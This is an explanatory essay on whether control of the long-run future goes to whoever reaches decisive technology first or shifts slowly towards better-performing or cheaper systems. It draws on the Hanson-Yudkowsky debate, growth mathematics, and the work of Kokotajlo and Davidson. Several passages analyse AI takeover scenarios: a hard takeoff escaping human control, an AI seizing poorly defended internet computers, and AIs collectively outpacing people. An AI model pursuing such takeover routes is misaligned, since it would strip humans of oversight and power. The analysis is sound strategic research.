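# First arrival versus performance and cost in contests over the long-run future

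## What are the two ways a contest over the long-run future can be decided?

Many writers on the far future ask who or what will control most of its resources, and for how long. The candidates include states, firms, AI systems and value systems. Economists, evolutionary theorists and philosophers have given two broad answers. One is that whoever first reaches some decisive technology settles the matter early. The other is that nobody settles it early, and resources shift over decades or centuries towards whatever works better or costs less. The difference matters in practice for AI. A developer who pauses for three months to make a system safe may lose everything if first arrival decides the contest. If performance and cost decide it, the pause hardly matters, but a safety measure that permanently makes the system two per cent more expensive to run might matter.

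Two simplified cases show the contrast. In the first, two laboratories are each building a machine that could break into any computer network and sabotage any rival project. One laboratory finishes in March and the other expects to finish in June. If the first machine can shut down the second laboratory in April, the second machine will never be finished. It doesn't matter that the second design was cheaper to run or would have been the better machine within a year.

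In the second case, two firms sell AI systems that do the same office work. Neither firm can stop the other from trading, and one system costs slightly less to run. Each year some customers switch to the cheaper system, which gives its firm a little more to spend on expansion. No single year is decisive, and customers start to move back if the other firm finds a large enough saving. But if the cost gap persists, the cheaper system ends up with nearly all of the market, even if the other system had the market to itself for the first five years.

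In a *timing contest*, the first to reach some threshold takes all or nearly all of the prize. A *performance-and-cost contest* has no such threshold, and shares of resources shift towards whatever works better or costs less for as long as the competition lasts.

The winner of a timing contest gains the power to stop everyone else, which is hard to divide. In a performance-and-cost contest, the prize is a share that can grow or shrink, so a loser can come back. A firm that loses customers this year can copy its rival and win them back, but a laboratory that a rival has shut down cannot recover. A timing contest favours speed, secrecy and a readiness to take risks, which the winner needs only until it has won. Afterwards it can be wasteful or badly run, provided it can still hold others down. A performance-and-cost contest favours low cost, reliability and the habit of reinvesting, all of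 which the winner has to keep up. Contestants therefore cannot be ranked once and for all on a single scale of competitiveness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, gave the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

### Four terms

The threshold in a timing contest is usually some lead over rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. The holder might decline to use this advantage, or might use it gently.

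If the holder does use it, the result is a *singleton*, which Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Besides a world dictatorship, the definition covers a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. An ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton can also form without a race. States might create one by treaty, and Bostrom also allowed for one that arises because every advanced culture comes to hold the same values.

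*Lock-in* means that some feature of the world, such as who holds power or which values prevail, persists for a very long time. A singleton makes lock-in easier but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a world republic would be a singleton, but it could change its policies at every election. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. A performance-and-cost contest could also end in lock-in, even without a ruler, if one type of system became so much cheaper than every alternative that none of them could become established again.

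*Diffusion* is the spread of technology from leaders to followers by copying, trade, publication, hiring or theft. It makes timing less likely to decide a contest, because a lead that lasts six months is useful only to someone who can do something irreversible within that time. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) lists diffusion among the forces that can shrink an early lead in AI until rivals converge. In its simulations, the lead compounds instead once economic feedback passes a critical strength.

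### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had an early and unusually full debate about the two pictures on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They disagreed over whether one AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself at explosive speed. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. He thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

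Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps its improvements private and emerges only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and didn't displace any competitors. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that small insights accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

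Engelbart's story is limited evidence in this dispute, because Yudkowsky agreed that computer tools like Engelbart's could never have sustained an explosion. His argument was about projects that no longer depend on outsiders. A chip company today must buy electricity, machinery and science from the rest of the world, so an improvement inside the company speeds up only a small part of what it needs. Yudkowsky imagined a world with cheap, very fast computers in which one country gets working emulations of human researchers a day before its rivals. The emulations run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them roughly a year of thinking, which they use to make themselves ten times faster. The next hour gives them about ten years. By the end of the day, the country is ahead of its rivals by much more than a day's ordinary progress. Yudkowsky did not believe in this particular future,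 but used it to argue that races become less stable as a project does more of its own research and produces more of its own supplies.

Hanson's reply concerned what he called locality, or how far gains would be concentrated in one project. If AI systems get better mainly by accumulating content, meaning knowledge and modular parts, and developers share standards and much of that content, the whole AI sector could grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind. A lone project could break away only if a few deep insights into architecture mattered far more than content and arrived in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that would fall well short of what a takeover required. He had seen no sign of such a sequence in AI research.

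Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a common framework when Yudkowsky described three technological landscapes. In a smooth landscape, no participant can take everything, even if nobody shares technology. In a steep one, a participant who hoards technology pulls ahead through compound growth, but sharing keeps the leader's portion small. In a landscape with cliffs, some discovery lets whoever makes it take over, whether or not the others have been sharing. Yudkowsky thought the landscape was steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. Hanson had warned that people who expect a winner-take-all fight stop cooperating and so bring one about. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen, but only in a steep landscape. If he was right about steep landscapes, how far technology spreads in them is partly a choice, and the contestants' beliefs help determine which kind of contest they are in.

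The exchange is best read as history. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected advanced AI to come from hand-written programs or emulated brains, but the AI industry has since turned to training large neural networks on data. Neither had measurements of AI systems speeding up AI research. Their central question is still relevant without those assumptions. They asked whether an improvement made in one place stays there long enough, and compounds fast enough, to outrun everyone else's reaction. When Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years, Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project could keep a secret for two years.

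### One power or many

Most later writers met this contrast in the form Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave it. The book has one chapter on decisive strategic advantage and another on multipolar scenarios, in which several powers hold advanced AI. On decisive strategic advantage, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book, reports the claim that a lead of months might be enough for the front-runner to suppress its rivals and establish a singleton.

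However, whether timing or performance decides a contest does not determine whether it ends with one power or many. A race can leave many powers if three projects finish in the same week, and a long commercial struggle can end with one firm owning everything. An outcome with many powers may not last, either. The summary by Productivity Readers also reports Bostrom's view that a second technological leap, after the arrival of superintelligence, could give one of the survivors a decisive advantage, or that the survivors might unite by treaty.

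Mistakes are easier to correct when many powers remain. Bostrom pointed out that if a state adopts a ruinous economic system, it may lose ground to its neighbours, people may leave, and better technology may arrive from abroad. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so nothing outside it could correct it in these ways. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is suggestive at best, since the step from a few large powers to one has no precedent.

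### Mixed cases

Most real contests combine the two forms. UberTool, for example, wins its markets on cost, which makes the final stage a performance contest, but its costs are lower only because it ran a private cycle of improvement before anyone else did.

Races also occur inside longer competitions. Hanson's list of factors that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest included resources that cost much less to seize and defend than they are worth. Whoever reaches such a resource first gains an advantage that doesn't depend on being better. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. A firm that signs up the only available power supply for a data centre does something similar, lawfully and on a smaller scale. The better system often wins the race, though, because a laboratory with better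 research tools tends to finish sooner.

Some thresholds that seem sharp are gradual. Yudkowsky considered a scenario in which one of a hundred groups working on self-replicating machines succeeds a week before the rest. By one estimate such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but even a week's lead might not be enough, because the leader would still have to develop weapons or some means of governing separately. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A factory might make half of its own parts, then 90 per cent, then all but one expensive chip. By the time one country reached 100 per cent, others would be close behind, with their nuclear missiles intact. The value of a head start therefore depends on how fast the leader grows and how gradual the threshold is.

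### Winning, waste and values

Arguments about these contests often merge three questions: who wins, how much the contestants waste in trying to win, and whether the winner's values are good. Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into this problem within days. Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor might dominate the others and wrote as if domination made a technology "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be benevolent, and Hanson reworded the sentence. Later Hanson described winner-take-all technology as "total war". Yudkowsky replied that winner-take-all is a property of the technology and doesn't determine whether anyone fights over it or what the winner does next.

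Their preferences also differed largely because they worried about different kinds of waste. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent, in part because many armed powers would spend vast resources on defence and on grabbing territory before others could. Hanson was wary of the war that might be needed to create a singleton. Both worries can be correct, but they don't help predict who would win.

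Carlsmith most sharply separates the problem of wasteful competition from the problem of which values win. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals all round, so a credible agreement would leave everyone better off, and the difficulty is enforcing it. But a contestant that only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible, and gains an advantage from wanting this, has no reason to sign, because it prefers the outcome that the others dread. Competition could then be perfectly efficient and still lead to a future shaped by values that almost nobody today would endorse.

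The winner could also be AIs as a group rather than a single AI. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky observed that it is easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking the humans whom the same rules protect. His argument addresses expropriation, but leaves open whether people could gradually lose their influence within the rules as AI systems do more of the work, a worry that writers now call gradual disempowerment.

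## When does a small advantage overtake a head start?

A firm whose system costs slightly less to run should eventually overtake a rival that had the market to itself for five years, but this could take ten years or a thousand. How long it takes depends on the two firms' growth rates and on how much room they have left to expand.

### The share equation

Suppose two contestants each reinvest what they earn, so that each grows in proportion to its present size. One grows at rate g and the other at rate g + s. The *growth-rate gap*, s, is the difference between their proportional growth rates. After t years the first has multiplied its size by e^(gt) and the second by e^((g+s)t). Dividing the second by the first removes g altogether:

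ratio after t years = ratio at the start × e^(st)

Relative size therefore depends only on the starting ratio, the gap in growth rates and the time elapsed. The result is the same in a booming market as in a shrinking one if the gap is the same. Carlsmith was particularly interested in contests like this, where winning helps a competitor win again.

A contestant with a 1 per cent share faces competitors whose combined size is 99 times its own. To reach 50 per cent, it has to grow 99-fold relative to them, which takes ln(99)/s years, where s is the gap in annual growth rates. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, that is about 460 years with a gap of 1 per cent a year, or 46 years with a gap of 10 per cent. Going from 50 to 99 per cent takes just as long. Most of the early change is hard to notice, because halfway through the time it takes to reach 50 per cent, the contestant still has only about 9 per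 cent.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for competing strains of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the Alpha variant of the coronavirus. When the gap is constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the new variant and the older strains rises in a straight line with slope s, so researchers can estimate s by fitting a line to test results. Alpha went from nothing to almost 100 per cent of cases in England in 25 weeks. A rise from 1 to 99 per cent in that time requires a gap of about 37 per cent a week. That is very large by the standards of firms or countries, but with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, 25 weeks is about 27 rounds of transmission.

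### A head start against a faster rival

A *head start* is the time by which one contestant reaches a given capability before another. Call it D, and suppose the early starter grows at g while its rival begins at the same size D years later and grows at g + s. When the rival begins, the early starter is already e^(gD) times as large. The rival closes that ratio at rate s, so it needs gD/s years to draw level. Adding the D years before it began gives the time from the early starter's beginning to the moment of overtaking:

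overtaking time = D(1 + g/s)

If an early starter doubles every year and has a six-month head start on a rival whose growth rate is proportionally 2 per cent higher, g/s is 50 and the rival draws level after 51 half-years, or 25.5 years. The early starter was only about 1.4 times as large when the rival began, but a 2 per cent advantage closes even that gap slowly. By the time the rival catches up, both have grown nearly fifty-million-fold.

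The catch-up time depends on whether the rival's advantage is proportional or a fixed number of percentage points. If the rival grew two percentage points a year faster than the early starter's continuous rate of 69 per cent, it would catch up in about 18 years. A proportional advantage is the appropriate assumption when the advantage speeds up every round of growth. *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity* models an early coronavirus mutation this way, with cases of the mutated form growing at a fixed multiple of the older form's rate.

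With a proportional advantage, the time needed to overtake a six-month head start does not depend on how fast the contestants grow. It is 25.5 years whether the early starter doubles every month or every 23 years, but the amount of growth in that time differs greatly. At 3 per cent a year, typical of a healthy economy today, the early starter doubles about once before the rival catches it. At one doubling a month, it would have to double 306 times, multiplying its size by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would stop long before then, with the early starter still ahead. A six-month head start therefore matters far more in a fast-growing world than in a slow one.

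### Three patterns of growth

The overtaking formula assumes exponential growth. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, worked with a more general law that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had used for self-copying molecules:

dx/dt = kx^q

The left-hand side is the speed of growth, x is the contestant's size, k measures its ability, and q sets how growth depends on size. If q is 1, a contestant twice as large adds twice as much each year, which is exponential growth. If q is below 1, it adds less than twice as much, and its size follows a power of time, such as the square. If q is above 1, it adds more than twice as much, so its proportional growth rate rises as it gets larger, which is hyperbolic growth.

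All three patterns occur. Karev and Koonin give q = 1/2 for short strands of genetic material that copy themselves in a test tube, because the finished copies get in the way of further copying. A firm whose new branches take customers from its old ones might grow in a similar way. Karev and Koonin's example of hyperbolic growth is the human population, with q = 2. That pattern held for much of history but ended in the twentieth century.

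A head start has a different effect under each type of growth, even when the contestants have equal ability. In the example below, both contestants begin at size 1, one a year before the other. The power-law pair have q = 1/2 and k = 2, the exponential pair double every year, and the hyperbolic pair have q = 2 and k = 0.1. The figures show how many times larger the early starter is than the later one.

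| Years since the early starter began | Power-law growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 |

Under power-law growth, the early starter's lead over the late starter shrinks in relative terms, although the absolute difference in size keeps growing. Under exponential growth, the ratio of their sizes never changes. For example, the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one and would stay so if both grew at the same exponential rate (Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio widens without limit. The early starter in the table would become infinitely large in year 10, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe growth until something slows it down. The longer that takes, the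 larger the lead becomes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this formula to ask whether a leading country could pull away from all the others.

The value of a slight advantage also differs among the three patterns. Karev and Koonin show that under power-law growth, the final shares depend only on k and q, not on starting sizes. With q = 1/2, the shares are proportional to the square of k. A contestant whose k is 2 per cent higher than that of its only rival ends with 51 per cent, and one whose k is 10 per cent higher ends with 55 per cent. Neither contestant drives the other out, however long they compete. Biologists call this "survival of everybody", as opposed to the "survival of the fittest" under exponential growth, where even the smallest lasting advantage ends in an almost complete takeover.

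Hyperbolic growth favours the competitor that is already larger, a pattern called "survival of the common". When q = 2, the proportional growth rate is k multiplied by x, so a newcomer a hundredth of the incumbent's size would need a k a hundred times as large to keep pace. A biological example is the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each one helps the next to copy itself. According to *Hypercycle*, a review of the subject, once one ring has won, another is very unlikely to replace it, even if the newcomer is more efficient. The review uses this one-time selection to explain why life has a single genetic code. In the hyperbolic case in the table, a late starter that was 2 per cent better could overcome a head start of only about ten weeks. After any longer delay, it would fall further and further behind.

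### Counting in doublings

In exponential growth, a small advantage compounds with each doubling, so the number of doublings matters more than the number of years. The room for growth limits how many doublings there can be. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that used all of the sun's energy might grow by a factor of a billion, if raw materials allowed. Growth by that factor takes only about 30 doublings.

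At the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years or so, 30 doublings would take about 900 years. Forethought roughly estimates that physical capital would double every year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the work people do), so the same expansion would take 30 years. The gap in annual growth rates would be very different in the two cases, but the same proportional advantage would have the same total effect, because it would apply over 30 doublings in both.

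Suppose two contestants start level, but one bears costs that slow its growth by a factor of 1.05. When the faster one has doubled 30 times, the slower one has doubled 30/1.05, or about 28.6, times. The difference of 1.4 doublings makes the faster one about 2.7 times as large, a split of about 73:27. With a factor of 1.01, the split is about 55:45. The table extends this illustrative calculation. Its last column gives the head start that would have let the slower one finish level, assuming it doubles once a year.

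| Factor by which costs slow growth | Doublings the slower side completes | Final split | Head start needed to finish level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 29.7 | 55:45 | 4 months |
| 1.02 | 29.4 | 60:40 | 7 months |
| 1.05 | 28.6 | 73:27 | 17 months |
| 1.10 | 27.3 | 87:13 | 33 months |
| 1.25 | 24.0 | 98:2 | 6 years |

A 2 per cent advantage offsets a head start of about seven months over the whole expansion. Small differences in cost therefore leave the slower contestant with a large share of the total, while a 25 per cent difference leaves it with almost nothing. In space, differences in travel speed also matter, but their effect has to be calculated differently.

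The calculation assumes that shares stop changing when expansion stops. If every contestant then holds secure property in whatever it has reached, the final split is permanent. If they can still buy, undercut or attack one another, the better performer keeps gaining even without overall growth, and the limit of 30 doublings does not protect a slower contestant. In a biological population of constant size, for example, a fitter type displaces the others because individuals die and its offspring take more than their share of the vacant places.

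### One-off costs and compounding costs

A one-time loss has the same effect as a delay. If a firm loses a third of its capital in a fire and then grows at the same exponential rate as before, it stays a third smaller than it would have been. If two otherwise equal contestants double in size every year and one is delayed by three months, their shares will be about 54% and 46%, whether measured after five years or fifty.

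Even a very large one-off loss can look small when growth is fast. Forethought considers a leading country that suddenly cuts off trade, and supposes that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months at one doubling a year. If only one country suffered the loss, it would regain its old output in the same time, but its size relative to the rest would still be a third of what it could have been. Under hyperbolic growth, this relative loss would increase over time, because a smaller contestant grows more slowly.

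A recurring cost compounds only if it reduces what the contestant reinvests. Two firms that each have capital of 100 and earn a return of 40 a year grow at 40 per cent if they reinvest everything. If a safety rule or a tax takes 5 per cent of one firm's return every year, that firm grows at 38 per cent, and its size relative to its rival halves about every 35 years. But suppose the owners of each firm reinvest 30 and spend the other 10 on themselves. If the burdened firm's owners pay the charge of 2 out of their own spending, the firm grows as fast as its rival. In markets, the gap in growth rates therefore depends on how much owners save, and also on how accurate their beliefs about future returns are.

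Thin margins have the opposite effect. Imagine a firm with sales of 100 a year, costs of 90 and a surplus of 10, all of which it reinvests. A measure that costs 2 per cent of sales takes a fifth of the surplus and so cuts the firm's growth rate by a fifth. By the time an unburdened rival has doubled 30 times, the split between the rival and the firm is 98:2. If the measure had reduced the growth rate itself by only 2 per cent, the split would have been 60:40. The effect of a "2 per cent cost" therefore depends on what it is 2 per cent of. A firm that can charge its customers for the measure, or that earns a large surplus, loses much less.

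Carlsmith separates the disadvantage incurred in getting an AI system to pursue a goal from the disadvantage of the goal itself, which might, for example, rule out certain tactics. Either can be a one-time loss or a lasting reduction in growth, so the same calculation applies to both.

### Loss by chance

The share equation describes contestants that are already numerous. A newcomer may die out before its advantage has any effect. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) recounts how Ronald Fisher first worked this out for genes. Fisher assumed that the number of offspring varies at random around an average. In a population of constant size, that average is slightly above one for the carrier of a useful mutation. If the mutation gives a 10 per cent advantage, its first carrier still has a one-in-three chance of leaving no offspring.

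J.B.S. Haldane extended the calculation and found that a new mutation with a small advantage s per generation survives in the long run with a probability of about 2s. A mutation with a 10 per cent advantage therefore dies out about 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 per cent advantage about 98 per cent of the time. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) proved for a broad class of models that a single mutant with a small advantage, in a large population of constant size, survives with a probability of 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few individuals leave most of the next generation, luck matters more and the better type survives less often.

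Having many carriers is the best protection against losing a better type by chance. If a type with a 1 per cent advantage has 50 carriers whose fortunes are independent, the probability that at least one line survives is about 64 per cent. With 200 carriers, it is about 98 per cent. Beyond that point, chance rarely removes the better type, and the share equation becomes a good guide. The early starter has usually passed this stage before its rival begins, a benefit of the head start that the overtaking formula leaves out.

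*Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* also examines mutations that change the size of the whole population. A mutation is less likely to be lost early if it lets the population grow substantially from the first generation, and in the extreme case this risk almost disappears. The closest commercial parallel is a product that brings new customers into a market instead of having to take each sale from an incumbent.

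As in genetics, a rare and slightly better firm or AI design needs luck or protection until it becomes common. But Haldane's rule does not give its chances of success, because investors can keep a promising design alive through years of losses, competitors can copy it before the original company fails, and firms that depend on the same lender do not succeed or fail independently.

### How inferior competitors survive

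Even a common and lasting advantage does not always eliminate rivals. When it does, ecologists call the result *competitive exclusion*. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which several types grow exponentially on one shared resource. As the resource becomes scarce, all the types grow more slowly. Eventually the type with the highest capacity for growth only holds steady, so the others shrink until they disappear.

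This result depends on the contestants needing the same resource. If different resources limit their growth, several can persist. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* considers simple genetic molecules built from four kinds of chemical unit. These units can support at most four competing types, each consisting of a strand and its complement, unless something else also regulates their numbers. Similarly, a firm limited by its supply of electricity and one limited by its supply of skilled engineers can both persist, but if electricity comes to limit both, one can drive out the other.

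Contestants can also survive by limiting their own growth. Varga and Szathmáry showed that all competing types survive under the power-law formula, but Kovács and colleagues argue that the formula exaggerates this. In the formula, a type's proportional growth rate rises towards infinity as the type becomes rare, so no type can die out. Kovács and colleagues modelled the chemistry directly. Strands of the same type stick together, and paired strands cannot copy themselves, so each type slows down as it becomes common. A rare type has few partners to pair with, so it grows faster, but its growth rate stays finite. If that rate is below the rate at which strands wash out of the system, the type dies out, so only a limited number of types can coexist.

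Kovács and colleagues then added a type whose single strands do not pair up, which lets it grow exponentially. Some of the self-limiting types could still survive beside it, but their quantities stayed fixed, and any further increase in the total came from the exponential type. It could become far more common than the others even if it copied itself more slowly, because it did not lose working strands to pairing. In a changing environment, chance could eliminate the small remaining populations. Coexistence among self-limiting contestants is therefore fragile when a contestant without that limit arrives.

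Trade protects weaker competitors in a different way, by linking their growth to that of stronger ones. Forethought argues that when two countries trade extensively, the combined economy matters more for growth than either country alone. Shared knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose nine-tenths of each firm's progress comes from tools and discoveries that everyone can buy or read about, and the rest comes from its own research. A firm whose research is 10 per cent more productive than its rival's then progresses only 1 per cent faster overall.

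Finally, an advantage can become a disadvantage. Blanquart and colleagues compared virus variants that cause the same number of new infections, but some sooner than others. A variant that infects people sooner goes through more rounds of transmission in the same period. It therefore gains ground in a growing epidemic, where each round is larger than the last, and loses ground in a declining one, where each round is smaller. In their simulations, such a variant could rise for a time and then fall as transmission declined, even though the variant itself had not changed.

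When the gap varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly gaps determines how much the ratio changes. A firm that grows two percentage points faster than its rival during ten good years and one point slower during twenty bad ones ends where it began relative to the rival. A firm with a better average can still lose if the bad years come first and it runs out of money before conditions change.

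## Can a temporary lead in AI become permanent?

A head start can last in two ways. The lead may widen by itself, as it does in hyperbolic growth, or the leader may use it to take something that its rivals can never recover. Writers on AI have described three routes by which a developer or a country might make a lead last.

One route to a permanent lead is the feedback at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument, in which AI speeds up AI research. A strong version of this feedback is called an *intelligence explosion*. Another route is military, since a state with far better weapons or hacking tools could disarm its rivals or stop them from building advanced AI. The last is economic, since a country might grow, without attacking anyone, until the rest of the world's output was negligible by comparison. A lead in research would also help with the military and economic routes by improving weapons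 and factories.

Much of the early discussion concerned a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people and escapes their control. Sotala (2016) explained in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that this possibility matters mainly because it makes getting the AI's values right at the first attempt much more important. But a decisive strategic advantage might also arise without a hard takeoff.

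### A decisive lead from gradual progress

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the sceptics' main premise, assuming that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many projects advancing together. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would at some point be able to take over the world if it chose to.

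His evidence came from military history. He borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead has about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state would have had a 400-point advantage over the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage.

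A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present pace while research accelerated. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

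The historical comparison is loose. If the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have lacked the trade and supply lines that its army depended on, so judging it by its weapons alone would overstate its strength. Secrecy is also expensive, because a project that sells little has to rely on investors' money while its rivals trade with one another and reinvest their earnings.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw in his original argument and withdrew it. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone's pace then rises tenfold, a follower can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 discoveries.

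Faster progress shortens the lead needed for dominance, measured in years, but doesn't reduce the number of discoveries needed. If dominance takes thirty years of progress at the old pace, it takes 3,000 discoveries, and the leader has only 300. It has to multiply its hoard by ten during the acceleration, which is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo used the analogy of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most discoveries are public, the leader's lead in time shrinks.

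He still thought that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. In his view, it would probably be enough for one company to make 30 per cent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The argument then depends on how much of its progress a leader makes alone and keeps to itself.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson examined the economic route in a 2025 Forethought article that he described as speculative and tentative. He set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

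Today a country can spend extra output on machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. Davidson argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and capable robots, it could. More output would then pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise, as in hyperbolic growth. If countries did not trade with or copy one another, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, and his argument fails if they are right.

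Because trade links countries' growth, a leader has to outgrow the rest of the world combined. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight gives a share of 73 per cent. A single precedent doesn't make such a rise likely. A bloc could reach the threshold more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce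 more than half of world output.

Even a country above the threshold would depend on foreign suppliers, because no country can make advanced computer chips alone without a large loss of productivity. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print chips. Davidson replies that when growth is fast, even a severe loss of output lasts only a short time. A leader that could survive a break in trade could also threaten one to negotiate better terms, or separate from its partners gradually.

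This reply may underrate the suppliers' bargaining power. A company with a monopoly on a vital machine can refuse a poor offer and wait for the second-place country to catch up. If the leader tries to replace the company, the company can work with the second-place country, which then recovers some of the lost ground.

Forming a bloc would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

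Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. If a company sells access to its AI, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. If it sells a robot, somebody can take it apart. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. OpenAI's launch of its o1 model included a graph showing how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build.

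The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn far more by selling its services abroad than by keeping them at home. Its AI might tell workers in a German factory how to convert their machines to make advanced robots. Germany would then have robots that could build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer, and it would risk losing the business to Chinese competitors.

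Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks two groups are most likely to make that effort. One is a bloc of allies that wants to exclude authoritarian rivals, as some countries already try to do with export controls on AI chips. The other is a small group that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

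### Can copying keep up?

In comments on the article, Kokotajlo replied that Davidson had overestimated diffusion. Human engineers take time to obtain a new product, work out how it was made and build their own version. If this takes a year and the leader is progressing at a hundred times the normal speed, the leader will have made a century of ordinary progress before the first copy appears. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would replace the employees who might leak secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start, perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

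Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well. A follower using an older AI, or one rented from the leader's companies, would start with the finished product and whatever its makers had published. He saw no reason why AI would speed up original research more than it would speed up copying.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind a country of people without AI help facing a superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that the followers had powerful AI too. Kokotajlo agreed that if both sides had similar systems, AI might speed up copying almost as much as research. Davidson agreed that if progress were fast enough, a follower whose AI was six months behind might copy too slowly to catch up.

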